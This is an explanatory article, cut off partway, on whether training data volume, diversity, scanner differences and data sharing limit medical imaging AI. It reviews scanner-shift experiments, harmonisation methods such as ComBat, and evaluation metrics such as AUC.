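# Training data as the main limit on medical imaging AI: volume, diversity, scanner differences and data sharing

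## How imaging models learn from scans, and the claim that data limit them

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a scan, or a digital picture of a tissue slide, and returns a judgement about it, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, where a tumour ends, or how likely a breast mass is to be cancer. The software learns to make these judgements from example scans rather than from rules written by programmers. Many models read scans well at the hospital that supplied the examples and worse at the next hospital. A common view is that they had too few examples, from too few scanners and too few kinds of patient, and that hospitals must therefore share their scans. Below, a "site" is a hospital or hospital system that contributes scans, with its own scanners, protocols and patients.

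### Training

An imaging model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. It takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and produces a score, say between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). In supervised learning, the usual method, every training scan has a label with the right answer. The training program runs a scan through the formula, calculates a penalty from the gap between the score and the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the penalty. For a diseased scan, a standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.3 gives a penalty of 1.20 and a score of 0.4 gives 0.92. The program repeats this process over the whole training set many times.

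The training procedure does not distinguish signs of disease from other features that correlate with the label. If a hospital's marker on the X-ray predicts pneumonia in the training set, the model can also lower its penalty by using the marker. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied a model that classifies the edge of a mass in a patch of a mammogram and uses that to estimate whether the mass is malignant. Its training set held 516 images from Duke University's hospitals, which were expanded to 5,000 through random flips, rotations and crops, a technique called data augmentation. The model also started with weights from a network trained on everyday photographs. Both steps help when scans are few, but augmentation doesn't add images from other machines or patients.

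Newer systems, called foundation models, need fewer labels but more images. A foundation model first trains on a large set of unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, and researchers then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller labelled set. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, gives the shortage of labelled scans as the main reason for building such models.

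### Testing, and how to read an AUC

Developers hold some scans back from training so that they can test the model on new cases. When those cases come from the same site or sites as the training data, this is an internal test. It shows whether the model has learned something beyond the individual training scans, but it cannot show whether the model depends on that site's scanners or patients, because the test scans share them. External validation uses cases from a site that supplied no training data. (Developers also speak of a "validation set", the scans they use to monitor training; that is a different thing and usually comes from the original site.)

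The most common score in both kinds of test is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. For example, if a model gives three diseased patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. The diseased patient scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

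The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If images at another hospital come out paler and every score halves, the AUC is still 0.89 because the order is unchanged. But software that raises an alarm at 0.5 now detects none of the three diseased patients, when before it detected two. A good AUC at a new site is necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

AUC also does not reflect how rare a disease is. If each healthy patient in the example had 99 copies with the same score, there would be 300 healthy patients and three diseased ones, but the AUC would stay the same. A doctor working down the list from the highest score would now see 100 healthy patients before reaching the third diseased one. The AUPRC does reflect this, because it averages precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased) over all levels of recall (the share of diseased cases that the model flags). In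 the original six cases, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 as each diseased patient is reached, which averages 0.92. With 300 healthy patients, the last figure falls to 3/103 and the average to 0.68. Guessing would score about 0.01, the share of diseased cases in the set, so an AUPRC means little unless that share is known.

When Moffett and colleagues moved the breast-mass model from Duke to Emory University, its AUC for malignancy fell from 0.84 to 0.74. With 78 test images at Duke and 103 at Emory, that drop is within the range of chance. Its AUC for classifying the edge of the mass fell from 0.95 to 0.63, which is more than chance would explain. The alarm threshold set at Duke wrongly flagged 18 of 42 benign images there and 65 of 76 at Emory. The third test set, from the software company iCAD, held 449 masses, of which only two were benign. An AUC on that set is close to meaningless, because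 each benign mass accounts for half of the benign-malignant pairs it is calculated from.

### From patient to file

When a doctor orders a chest CT, a radiographer positions the patient, may inject a contrast agent, and sets the X-ray dose and slice thickness. The scanner, which may come from GE, Siemens, Philips or another maker, measures how much of the beam passes through the body from many angles. Reconstruction software calculates cross-sections from those measurements, and the hospital's choice of filter makes them smoother, or sharper and grainier. Other software may adjust brightness and contrast. The images go into a file in the DICOM format, the international standard for medical images, and then into the hospital's picture archive (PACS), where the radiologist opens them. *How does DICOM support big data management?* (2021) describes this workflow.

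Two hospitals can differ at every step and both still produce good scans. The last step is easy to overlook. In the mammography study, proprietary software had already adjusted the Emory images before the researchers received them, whereas the Duke and iCAD images were adjusted from the raw files.

To prepare a tissue slide, a laboratory fixes the tissue in a preservative, cuts it into very thin sections and stains them, most often pink and purple. A slide scanner then photographs each section at high magnification and compresses the image. The depth of the stain varies between laboratories and the colours vary between scanners, but pathologists ignore both differences.

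### Four ways in which sites differ

Technical variation is one of several reasons a model can fail at another site. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classified these reasons by which link between patient, image and label changes from site to site. They write Z for the patient's true anatomy, X for the image and Y for the label.

In acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image, so P(X|Z), the distribution of images X given anatomy Z, changes. Of the 78 Duke test mammograms, 63 came from GE machines and 15 from Hologic machines, while all 103 from Emory came from Hologic machines.

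Population shift is a change in who is scanned, P(Z). *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025) found that models trained on adults increasingly report an enlarged heart in healthy young children. Changing the scanner would not fix this error, because young children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do.

Sites also differ in prevalence, P(Y), the share of people who have the disease. Pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, affects under 1% of people in a screening setting, but researchers often train models on artificially balanced numbers of sick and healthy patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* (2026) calculates that, in screening, a model that correctly clears 90% of healthy people would raise about ten false alarms for every true case. This can happen even if the model tells sick people from healthy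 people as well as it did in the laboratory.

Labelling differs when two sites would give the same image different labels, which changes P(Y|X). One radiologist labelled the edges of all the Duke masses, in both the training and test sets. At Emory, several radiologists recorded them during routine screening. Radiologists are known to disagree moderately about these edges, so some of the fall from 0.95 to 0.63 may reflect differences between radiologists rather than the model. The malignancy labels came from biopsies at every site, so Moffett and colleagues trust the malignancy results more.

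(Castro and colleagues list a fifth difference, in how the disease itself shows up in the body. For present purposes it can go with population shift.)

Sharing scans does not remedy all four. Training scans from more sites can plausibly help with new scanners and new kinds of patient. Castro and colleagues point out that a model is not guaranteed to handle any variation missing from its training set. A difference in prevalence calls mainly for recalibration, which means adjusting the scores and the alarm threshold to how common the disease is locally. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes a workflow for this, and warns that accuracy and F1, two of the most popular metrics in the field, change with prevalence. Adding more scans with inconsistent labels just adds to the inconsistency, and someone may have to relabel them.

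In practice, scanner and population differences occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on sharp images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner, mostly of younger men, that is then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and older patients. Worse, a model trained on such data could learn to treat image quality as a predictor of cancer. A lower AUC at a new hospital therefore shows that something differs without identifying what it is.

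### Why the early datasets were small

Deep learning, the many-layered kind of machine learning behind nearly all current imaging models, became prominent for its results on collections of millions of everyday photographs. Medical researchers had far less data. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) cite a list of sixteen "large" open medical datasets, which range from 267 to 65,000 people. Most published systems used even less data, often from a single hospital. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found a median of 460 patients.

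Hospitals have plenty of scans but no easy way to extract them for research. A picture archive can find every image of one patient, but it was not designed to find every scan with a given slice thickness or protocol, as *The Scottish Medical Imaging Archive* (2023) explains. Before researchers can use the scans, someone must remove names and dates, which can appear in many fields of the file and sometimes in the image itself. Several authorities may also have to approve the release.

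Assembling scans is slow even inside one organisation. *The Trials and Tribulations of Assembling Large Medical Imaging Datasets* (2021) describes how Magudia, Bridge and colleagues tried to retrieve 23,186 abdominal CT examinations from their own affiliated hospitals in Boston. Medical record numbers had lost their leading zeros, some examination numbers existed only for billing and had no images attached, and the original retrieval method at one hospital would have taken more than a year. Getting 22,852 usable examinations took three months and at least 300 hours of skilled work, before any scan was labelled.

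Labels are even harder to obtain. For the liver-tumour dataset in *YNetr* (2024), a chief physician spent 18 to 30 minutes outlining the tumours in each CT, even with software help, and a second physician then checked the result. Pathology images take longer to label because they are so large. *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023) timed a pathologist at 5 to 10 seconds per small patch of a breast cancer slide and estimated that labelling the 15 million patches in one public collection would take about 40,000 hours. As a result, hospitals can have large stores of images that nobody can use for supervised training, as Galbusera and Cina (2024) describe in *Image annotation and curation in radiology*. This obstacle is shrinking. According to Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, large language models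 can now extract accurate labels from radiologists' existing reports without the custom training that each such project used to need.

A shortage of scans is hardest to fix for rare diseases. No single hospital sees many children with a given cancer, however good its archive. *Application of artificial intelligence in paediatric oncology imaging* (2026) puts collaboration between institutions first among the ways to get more scans.

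### Three versions of the claim

By 2020 the complaint was standard. Willemink, Koszek and colleagues (2020), in *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning*, wrote that most groups had small samples from small geographic areas, and that the resulting algorithms generalised poorly. "Small samples" and "small areas" are separate faults, though, and the statement that data limit medical imaging AI can mean at least three things:

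1. The volume claim: models need more cases. If it is right, performance should keep rising as cases are added, even when they all come from the same sites.
2. The diversity claim: models need more varied cases, from more sites, scanners and patient groups. If it is right, a varied training set should beat a uniform one of the same size, above all in external validation.
3. The primacy claim: data are the main limit, ahead of training method, labels, evaluation and clinical workflow. If it is right, better data should gain more than improvements in any of those.

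Several researchers accept the first two claims but reject the third. The case for sharing scans between hospitals rests mostly on the claim about diversity, because if the only problem were too few scans, a large hospital could draw more from its own archive, except for rare diseases.

All three versions have current supporters. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) argues for volume on the basis of scaling laws, which describe how general-purpose models improve as data, model size and computing power grow. It looks to national data resources to supply that volume. In a 2025 lecture, Ron Summers of the US National Institutes of Health asked for both volume and diversity, in the form of "large datasets from different populations". Colin Jacobs's group at Radboud University Medical Center built a lung-nodule model that works with less data, but he told the Radiological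 Society of North America that he still expects more diverse data to help, particularly for rare kinds of nodule (*Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, 2026). *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) comes closest to the primacy claim. It holds that the quality of the training data largely determines how well medical AI can perform, although it counts consistent labels as part of that quality.

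The claim that data volume limits these models is the most directly disputed. *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) reports that increasing the number of unlabelled knee X-rays from 6,000 to 58,000 barely changed how well a model graded arthritis, though another task in the study did improve with more data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found that Alzheimer's diagnosis studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. They take this as a sign that size alone is not enough, but allow that much larger datasets may still be necessary. *Ultrasound-based artificial intelligence for breast lesion classification* (2026) argues that bigger multi-hospital datasets are not enough unless researchers also measure and address the differences between machines.

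In *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) do not treat data as the main limit. They call data "a central bottleneck" but list it as one of eight problems, and they trace the root fault to a mismatch between what developers optimise and what clinicians have to decide. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, described a workflow problem rather than a data problem in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). He told Imaging Technology News that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding it flags.

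## Experiments that change only the scanner

To measure how much of a model's drop in performance at a new hospital is due to the scanners there, researchers have to change the scanner and keep everything else the same. Radiology researchers can rarely do this, because scanning the same volunteers on several MRI machines is expensive. Instead, they usually split an existing dataset by scanner manufacturer, train on one part and test on the other. The experiment is easier in pathology, where researchers can scan the same glass slide on five scanners without changing the tissue.

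### Sorting scans by manufacturer

The broadest radiology experiment is *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, by Guo, Lu and colleagues at Duke University (2024). It used seven public datasets: four of CT, two of MRI and one of chest X-rays. The team divided each dataset into two groups by manufacturer, then randomly assigned two thirds of each group's patients to training, a sixth to tuning and a sixth to testing. They trained one model per group, tested it on both groups, and repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. The models were convolutional networks, the usual type for images before foundation models, and the team did nothing to adapt them to the unfamiliar scanners.

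The table gives the average AUCs. "Other" means all remaining manufacturers combined. The X-ray dataset identifies its manufacturers only by number. Guo and colleagues report only one direction for kidney CT.

| Scan and task | Trained on | AUC, same maker | AUC, different maker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney CT, tumour | Other | 0.819 | 0.763 | −0.056 |
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | GE | 0.932 | 0.900 | −0.032 |
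| Lung CT, malignant nodule | Other | 0.943 | 0.895 | −0.048 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour | GE | 0.942 | 0.924 | −0.018 |
| Head and neck CT, tumour | Other | 0.943 | 0.928 | −0.015 |
| Throat CT, papillomavirus status | GE | 0.749 | 0.751 | +0.002 |
| Throat CT, papillomavirus status | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.738 | +0.013 |
| Prostate MRI, tumour | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | −0.286 |
| Prostate MRI, tumour | Other | 0.692 | 0.657 | −0.035 |
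| Breast MRI, cancer stage above 2 | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | −0.072 |
| Breast MRI, cancer stage above 2 | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker 3 | 0.898 | 0.880 | −0.018 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker 5 | 0.917 | 0.801 | −0.116 |

Performance fell in ten of the thirteen comparisons. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. In the worst case, the score of a model trained on Siemens prostate scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on scans from other makers, which is no better than guessing. On throat CT, both models did very slightly better on the unfamiliar scanner, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was between 0.05 and 0.13, so those gains are noise.

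The ranking of MRI, X-ray and CT is less certain than the averages suggest, because the MRI figure comes from only two datasets and the X-ray figure from one. In the MRI datasets, the average loss was 0.16 for the prostate but 0.03 for the breast, slightly less than the loss for the lung CT models.

Each row of the table also compares two different groups of test patients, and one group may simply be harder to read. Rearranging the same numbers avoids this, by keeping the test patients fixed and changing only the training scanner. On prostate scans from other makers, the model trained on those makers scored 0.692 and the Siemens-trained model 0.505, so the loss is 0.187 rather than 0.286. On Siemens prostate scans, the loss from training on the wrong makers is 0.134 rather than 0.035. Training on the wrong scanner therefore hurt in both directions, and by more similar amounts than the table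 suggests. (The training sets may also have differed in size, because each was two thirds of whatever its manufacturers had supplied.)

In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues moved scans from the unfamiliar makers into the training set until they made up 10% to 50% of it. This changed little for kidney and lung CT, as one would expect, since there was little performance loss to correct. It clearly helped for prostate MRI in one direction, but the paper's description of which direction improved conflicts with its main results.

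### Why settings matter more in MRI

The Duke team's explanation for the ranking is physical. An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and records the signal that comes back from hydrogen nuclei. In a basic sequence the brightness of a tissue is roughly proportional to

(1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

T1 and T2 are properties of the tissue that describe how quickly its nuclei recover after a pulse and how quickly their signal fades. The protocol sets the repetition time (TR), which is the interval between pulses, and the echo time (TE), which is the delay before the scanner records the signal.

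If two tissues differ only in T2, with values of 80 and 100 milliseconds, the second looks 5% brighter than the first at an echo time of 20 milliseconds and 28% brighter at 100 milliseconds. If a model learned to spot tumours by that contrast, the contrast would be much weaker or much stronger at a hospital with a different protocol. Guo and colleagues had rescaled all their images to a standard mean and spread, but that cannot undo a change in the contrast between tissues. In the breast dataset, the GE and Siemens scans differed in echo time, repetition time and flip angle, a third setting that affects contrast.

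An X-ray image depends on how much of the beam each tissue absorbs, and absorption changes with the energy of the beam. At higher energies, ribs and other bones stand out less from soft tissue. Dose and beam angle also affect the image. CT uses X-rays too, but manufacturers calibrate its pixel values to a common scale, the Hounsfield scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Slice thickness, pixel size and dose still vary between CT scanners, though within narrower conventions than for plain X-rays.

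This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The Duke experiment did not vary one setting at a time, and manufacturers keep their image-processing software secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference the software causes. A newer study, Basu (2026), *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, fits the CT finding. Basu artificially altered abdominal CT slices and found that a general-purpose model still outlined the spleen reliably under moderate changes. The test was lenient because Basu gave the model a box around the spleen, taken from the correct outline.

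### Sorting by manufacturer also sorts patients

Splitting the data by manufacturer does not fully isolate the scanner's effect. The prostate scans in the Duke experiment came from three Dutch centres and the lung scans from seven American institutions. If one centre mostly used Siemens machines, comparing Siemens with other scanners partly compares hospitals, which differ in their patients and referral habits. Even within one hospital, doctors may send emergency patients to one machine and outpatients to another, or the hospital may have changed supplier during the years the dataset covers.

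*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) analysed 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage of liver scarring, accounted for 38% of the examinations on a Philips scanner, 61% on one Siemens scanner and 52% on another. A model could therefore use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis, a shortcut that would fail on a new machine.

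The same audit found a large apparent scanner effect that was partly a software error. One model had an AUC for cirrhosis of 0.726 on the third scanner when its training set included other patients from that machine. When the training set excluded the machine, the AUC was 0.171, far below chance, so the model usually ranked patients without cirrhosis above patients with it. Pritha and colleagues traced the gap to a fault in their own pipeline that had produced an empty image in place of the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations, unevenly across the scanners. A large drop on a new scanner is therefore a reason to check the image processing before attributing the drop to the scanner's physics.

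Matching patients helps separate scanner effects from differences in disease. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compared brain MRI from familiar and unfamiliar scanners after pairing scans with a similar volume of diseased tissue. Performance was still worse on the unfamiliar scanners, but the size of the loss depended partly on the type of model. Methods that reconstruct an image and flag whatever they fail to reproduce were more sensitive to the imaging protocol, while methods that compare more abstract features of the image mostly maintained their performance.

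### The same slide on several scanners

Some pathology experiments also use the weaker design. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Munich to tell from a small preview image whether a laboratory had frozen a tissue sample or embedded it in paraffin. The model's AUC was 0.94 on slides from the Leica scanner used in training, 0.88 on a public American collection scanned with a different Leica model, and 0.72 on both the Philips slides from Augsburg and the 3DHISTECH slides from Regensburg. Thaeter and colleagues attribute the fall to the scanners, but each hospital also had its own laboratory, so tissue preparation changed along with the scanner.

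The threshold set in Munich failed at Regensburg. Half the slides there were frozen, and the model classified exactly 50% correctly, no better than giving every slide the same answer.

Scanning the same slide on different scanners removes differences between patients and laboratories from the comparison. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 tissue slides on five scanners from Leica (two models), Roche, 3DHISTECH and Philips. They aligned the images and cut out ten matching regions per slide, which gave 480 regions in five versions each. When the team plotted the colours of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they seemed hardly to differ, but most separated clearly when each image was plotted relative to the matching image from a reference scanner.

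Ryu and colleagues then tested a model, trained on slides from two of the five scanners, that divides tissue into cancer, the supporting tissue around it, and background. For each region, they compared the model's outlines on one scanner with its outlines on another using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, scaled here from 0 to 100. The average over all ten pairs of scanners was 84.9, and the worst pair scored 75.6. The cells in each pair were the same, so all the disagreement came from scanning. The score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it cannot be used to determine which of two conflicting outlines was right.

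In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), a second group at the South Korean firm Lunit, tested whether foundation models had solved the problem. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners at one magnification, and again on one of the six at half that magnification. They built models on top of five well-known pathology foundation models to predict whether a tumour carried a mutation in the EGFR gene, which guides the choice of drug. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of a model's raw scores across scanners by the size of the mean score, then averaged the results over all specimens. A model unaffected by the scanner would get 0. The five models got between 0.32 and 0.45, so the raw score for one tumour typically varied by about a third or more of its average size.

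That measure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Raw scores can be positive or negative, with zero meaning even odds, so a small change in a score near zero is a large percentage change. Still, tumours with scores near zero are the ones for which a change of scanner is most likely to change the answer.

Carloni and colleagues reduced the variation by adding a second training objective alongside predicting mutations. This objective trained the model to produce similar internal representations for scans of the same specimen from different scanners, and dissimilar ones for scans of different specimens from the same scanner. It required repeat scans of only 54 specimens, which needed no mutation labels. Across five foundation models, the variation fell by between 8% and 69%, and the AUC for the mutation rose slightly in every one.

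They also varied how many scanner types went into this extra training. Consistency across all six test scanners improved by 27% with three types and kept improving until it levelled off at five. The best combinations always included a Hamamatsu and one particular Leica, while the worst most often contained the two Leica models together. This supports the diversity claim for scanners quite directly, because the number of specimens stayed the same and, at a given number of scanners, dissimilar machines improved consistency more than similar ones. It also suggests that the required diversity is modest, since one well-equipped laboratory, or a few cooperating ones, could cover five types.

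The effect of changing scanners differs between machines and across a slide. In *UWarp*, Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) scanned 50 breast cancer slides five times, on machines from four makers, and ran a model that predicts whether chemotherapy will clear the tumour. The model's scores for whole slides correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 between most pairs of scans, but at only 0.71 to 0.88 for pairs that included the 3DHISTECH machine. Scores for small patches of tissue agreed less well than scores for whole slides, because averaging over a slide cancels some of the errors. The patches with the largest disagreements tended to be dense with cells, and such patches are often the ones that matter in a tumour.

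Some models' output hardly changes with the scanner. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) took 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients in Erbil, in the Kurdistan region of Iraq, and scanned each slide on a Hamamatsu, a Leica and a low-cost compact scanner from Grundium. They tested one purpose-built model and two based on foundation models. All three had been trained to grade prostate cancer using 51,247 slides from Sweden and Norway.

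The study measured agreement between the grades from different scanners with weighted kappa, which equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On the standard scale of five cancer grades, the average across scanner pairs was 0.956 for the purpose-built model and 0.905 and 0.929 for the other two. On the finer Gleason score, the values ranged from 0.872 to 0.941. Most slides received the same grade on all three scanners, and most of the rest moved by one step. The models also agreed with pathologists about as well as pathologists agreed with one another (0.801 against 0.799), even though the patients, laboratory and scanners were new to the models.

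Several things may explain why this result is so much better than the one for EGFR. Kappa changes only when a score crosses the boundary between two grades, while the measure for the mutation models reflects every small change in score. Nearly half of the Iraqi slides were benign, and those are easier to agree on. Grading also depends on the shape of glands, which a pathologist can see on any decent scan, whereas a gene mutation leaves at most subtle traces. The Scandinavian training set was also very large. No experiment has separated these explanations, but the study shows that a model can work on a scanner or a population that was absent from its training data.

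*HERO* (2026) notes that current pathology models are still sensitive to scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which the AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but the calibration of the scores shifted. A hospital can correct that kind of error without retraining the model by setting a separate alarm threshold for each machine, for instance in mammography.

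### Retraining one stage on a few new scans

The best-known fix for scanner differences, and one of the oldest, comes from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the AI company DeepMind. They built a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's two networks. The first turns the raw scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, fluid or an imaging fault. The second uses only this map to recommend how urgently a specialist should see the patient, from "urgent" to "observation only".

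The first network was trained on 877 scans, with the tissues outlined by hand in about three slices of each. The second was trained on 14,884 scans with a known diagnosis. On 997 new patients scanned with the same type of Topcon device, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, about as often as the two best retina specialists in the study.

De Fauw and colleagues then tested the system on scans of 116 patients from a different maker's device, the Heidelberg Spectralis, and it made the wrong referral for 46.6% of them. The tissue maps showed that the errors came from the first network, which had mislabelled the unfamiliar texture as extra layers of retina. The second network's referrals were reasonable given those maps. The team outlined tissues in 152 Spectralis scans, added them to the original 877 and retrained only the first network. The error rate on the same 116 patients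 fell to 3.4%, or four patients.

With so few test cases, the true error rate could be twice the measured rate or more, but the fall from about 54 errors to four was not due to chance. The 152 scans were about 1% of the number used to build the system, and none had to be labelled with a diagnosis. In a small trial with a third device, from Zeiss, six outlined scans reduced the error rate less sharply, from 16.4% to 9.8%.

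A single network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5% on the original device, so the two-stage design did not improve accuracy there. Its advantage was that it separated interpreting the image from diagnosing disease, and only the first stage had to be retrained for a new scanner. The design works when a map of tissues contains everything needed for the diagnosis. De Fauw and colleagues warn that it may not suit tasks that depend on fine texture, which the map omits. Someone also has to outline the tissues in scans from each new type of device.

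This experiment gives mixed support to the argument for data sharing. It confirms that a model trained on one device can fail badly on another, even within one hospital group. But a small, well-chosen sample from the new device fixed the failure, and a hospital can collect such a sample itself, without a large pool of scans from elsewhere.

### Harmonisation

Harmonisation means processing images, or measurements taken from them, so that data from different scanners become comparable. Its most popular form in brain imaging, ComBat, began as a method for genetic data. It works on measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. ComBat assumes that each measurement x is a sum:

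x = α + Yβ + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average and Yβ is the part explained by the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and similar characteristics. The site adds a constant error, γ, and multiplies the remaining individual variation, ε, by a factor δ.

1. The researcher estimates all these quantities from patients at both sites.
2. The program subtracts the expected value for that kind of patient, and then the site's constant error γ, from each measurement.
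3. It divides what is left by δ, so that the spread matches too.
4. It adds the expected value for the patient back in.

Suppose a patient's measured volume is 4.1 millilitres and the expected volume is 3.5. If measurements at that site are 0.3 millilitres too high and exaggerate patients' differences from the expected volume by 50%, subtracting the 0.3 leaves the patient 0.3 above the expected volume. Dividing that difference by 1.5 reduces it to 0.2, so the corrected volume is 3.7 millilitres.

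A common test of harmonisation is whether a program can still tell where the data came from. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepResBat*, tried this on brain measurements from an American, an Australian and a Singaporean study of ageing and dementia, with 2,787 participants in all. For American and Australian participants matched by age, sex, diagnosis and cognitive score, a program named the right study every time before harmonisation. After ComBat it was right 69.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method, which replaces the straight-line corrections with more flexible ones, brought this down to 59%. (Not all of the original difference need have come from scanners, because the American study had used older versions of the software that measures the brain regions.)

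It is hard to remove scanner differences from medical images without also removing signs of disease. If one hospital sees more dementia than another, its scans ought to look different on average, and a method that forces the two sets to look alike must erase some of the evidence of dementia. An and colleagues found that a neural network that ignored patient differences left weaker links between brain volume and diagnosis than no harmonisation did. Another network, given information about those differences, created false links. When the team randomly shuffled the patients' ages and diagnoses, it still produced data in which brain volume was associated with them. ComBat and the team's preferred method did not create these false links.

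Another approach is to correct for scanner differences while training the model. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained a network to estimate age from brain scans, using three steps for each batch. The first step improves the age estimate. The second trains a separate classifier to identify the scanner from the network's internal description of the scan. The third alters that description until the classifier performs no better than chance.

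With scans from three British and American studies, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 34%, where chance is 33%. The average error in predicted age fell from 4.19 to 3.90 years in one study and from 2.89 to 2.56 in another, but rose from 3.24 to 3.38 in the largest. These changes are small compared with the improvement from using a varied training set. A network trained on the largest study alone had average errors of 16.5 and 13.8 years on the other two. The method also has the problem that An and colleagues later described. If one scanner's patients are mostly old and another's mostly young, a network that unlearns the scanner also unlearns age, so Dinsdale and colleagues had to restrict that step to ages that both scanners had in common.

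Newer work is less encouraging about scanners absent from training. In the liver audit, Pritha and colleagues applied ComBat and two simpler corrections to their measurements. The scanner remained identifiable, and the corrected model did not clearly outperform their plain deep-learning model. Adding a training step that hides the scanner, much like unlearning, did not outperform the plain model either. They also found that how strongly a model's features revealed the scanner did not predict how well the model worked on a new scanner, which casts doubt on the usual test of harmonisation.

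ComBat also needs a batch of scans from the new machine before it can correct any of them, and *PANDA* (2026) makes the same point about methods that adapt a model to a target scanner. Pathology may have a way around this. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compared identical tissue across devices and found that changing the scanner shifted the models' numerical descriptions of the tissue by a nearly constant amount. Subtracting that amount could in principle remove much of the scanner's effect, and *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tries to estimate the correction from regions within a slide. Correcting for differences between hospitals is harder because staining and patients differ too. When Pritha and colleagues tried ComBat on lymph-node slides from several hospitals, it did not improve results at a hospital outside the training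 set.

### Simulated scanner variety

A developer who cannot get scans from other machines can imitate them with data augmentation. The program randomly changes the colours, brightness, contrast or texture of each training image, rather than flipping or cropping it. The model then trains on the same tumour in many styles, so relying on any one style does not improve its predictions.

Ryu and colleagues found that random changes of colour and contrast raised the average agreement between scanners on their five-scanner slides from 84.9 to 86.8, and that of the worst pair from 75.6 to 78.7. They then added a second penalty. The model outlines both the original and the altered copy of each training image, and the total penalty is the usual error plus λ times the disagreement between the two outlines. This raised the average to 89.6 and the worst pair to 83.9. Their best variant, which took its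 styles from other training images, reached 90.3 and 85.4. Accuracy on ordinary test slides also rose slightly, from 80.0 to 82.1.

In this experiment, raising λ above 0.3 continued to increase consistency, but accuracy began to fall. This happens because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer every time.

Simulated scanner differences also have to resemble real ones. Guo and colleagues added random noise to their training images at ten different strengths. None of the strengths helped on the other manufacturer's scans, and the noise made the models worse on scans from both manufacturers. In the liver audit, Pritha and colleagues used more realistic changes, including blur and the gradual drift in brightness that MRI scanners produce across an image, but their models did no better than the plain model on unseen scanners. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*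 (2026) cites earlier research in which stacking many random changes helped models at new sites, but much less when the training set was small and came from few sites. Simulation seems to be most useful to developers who already have varied scans.

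## Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data

Testing a model at an outside hospital changes the scanner, the patients and the people who write the labels at once, so it is a poor way to find out why the model fails. But it is close to what happens when a hospital installs software that another hospital helped to build.

### How often performance falls, and by how much

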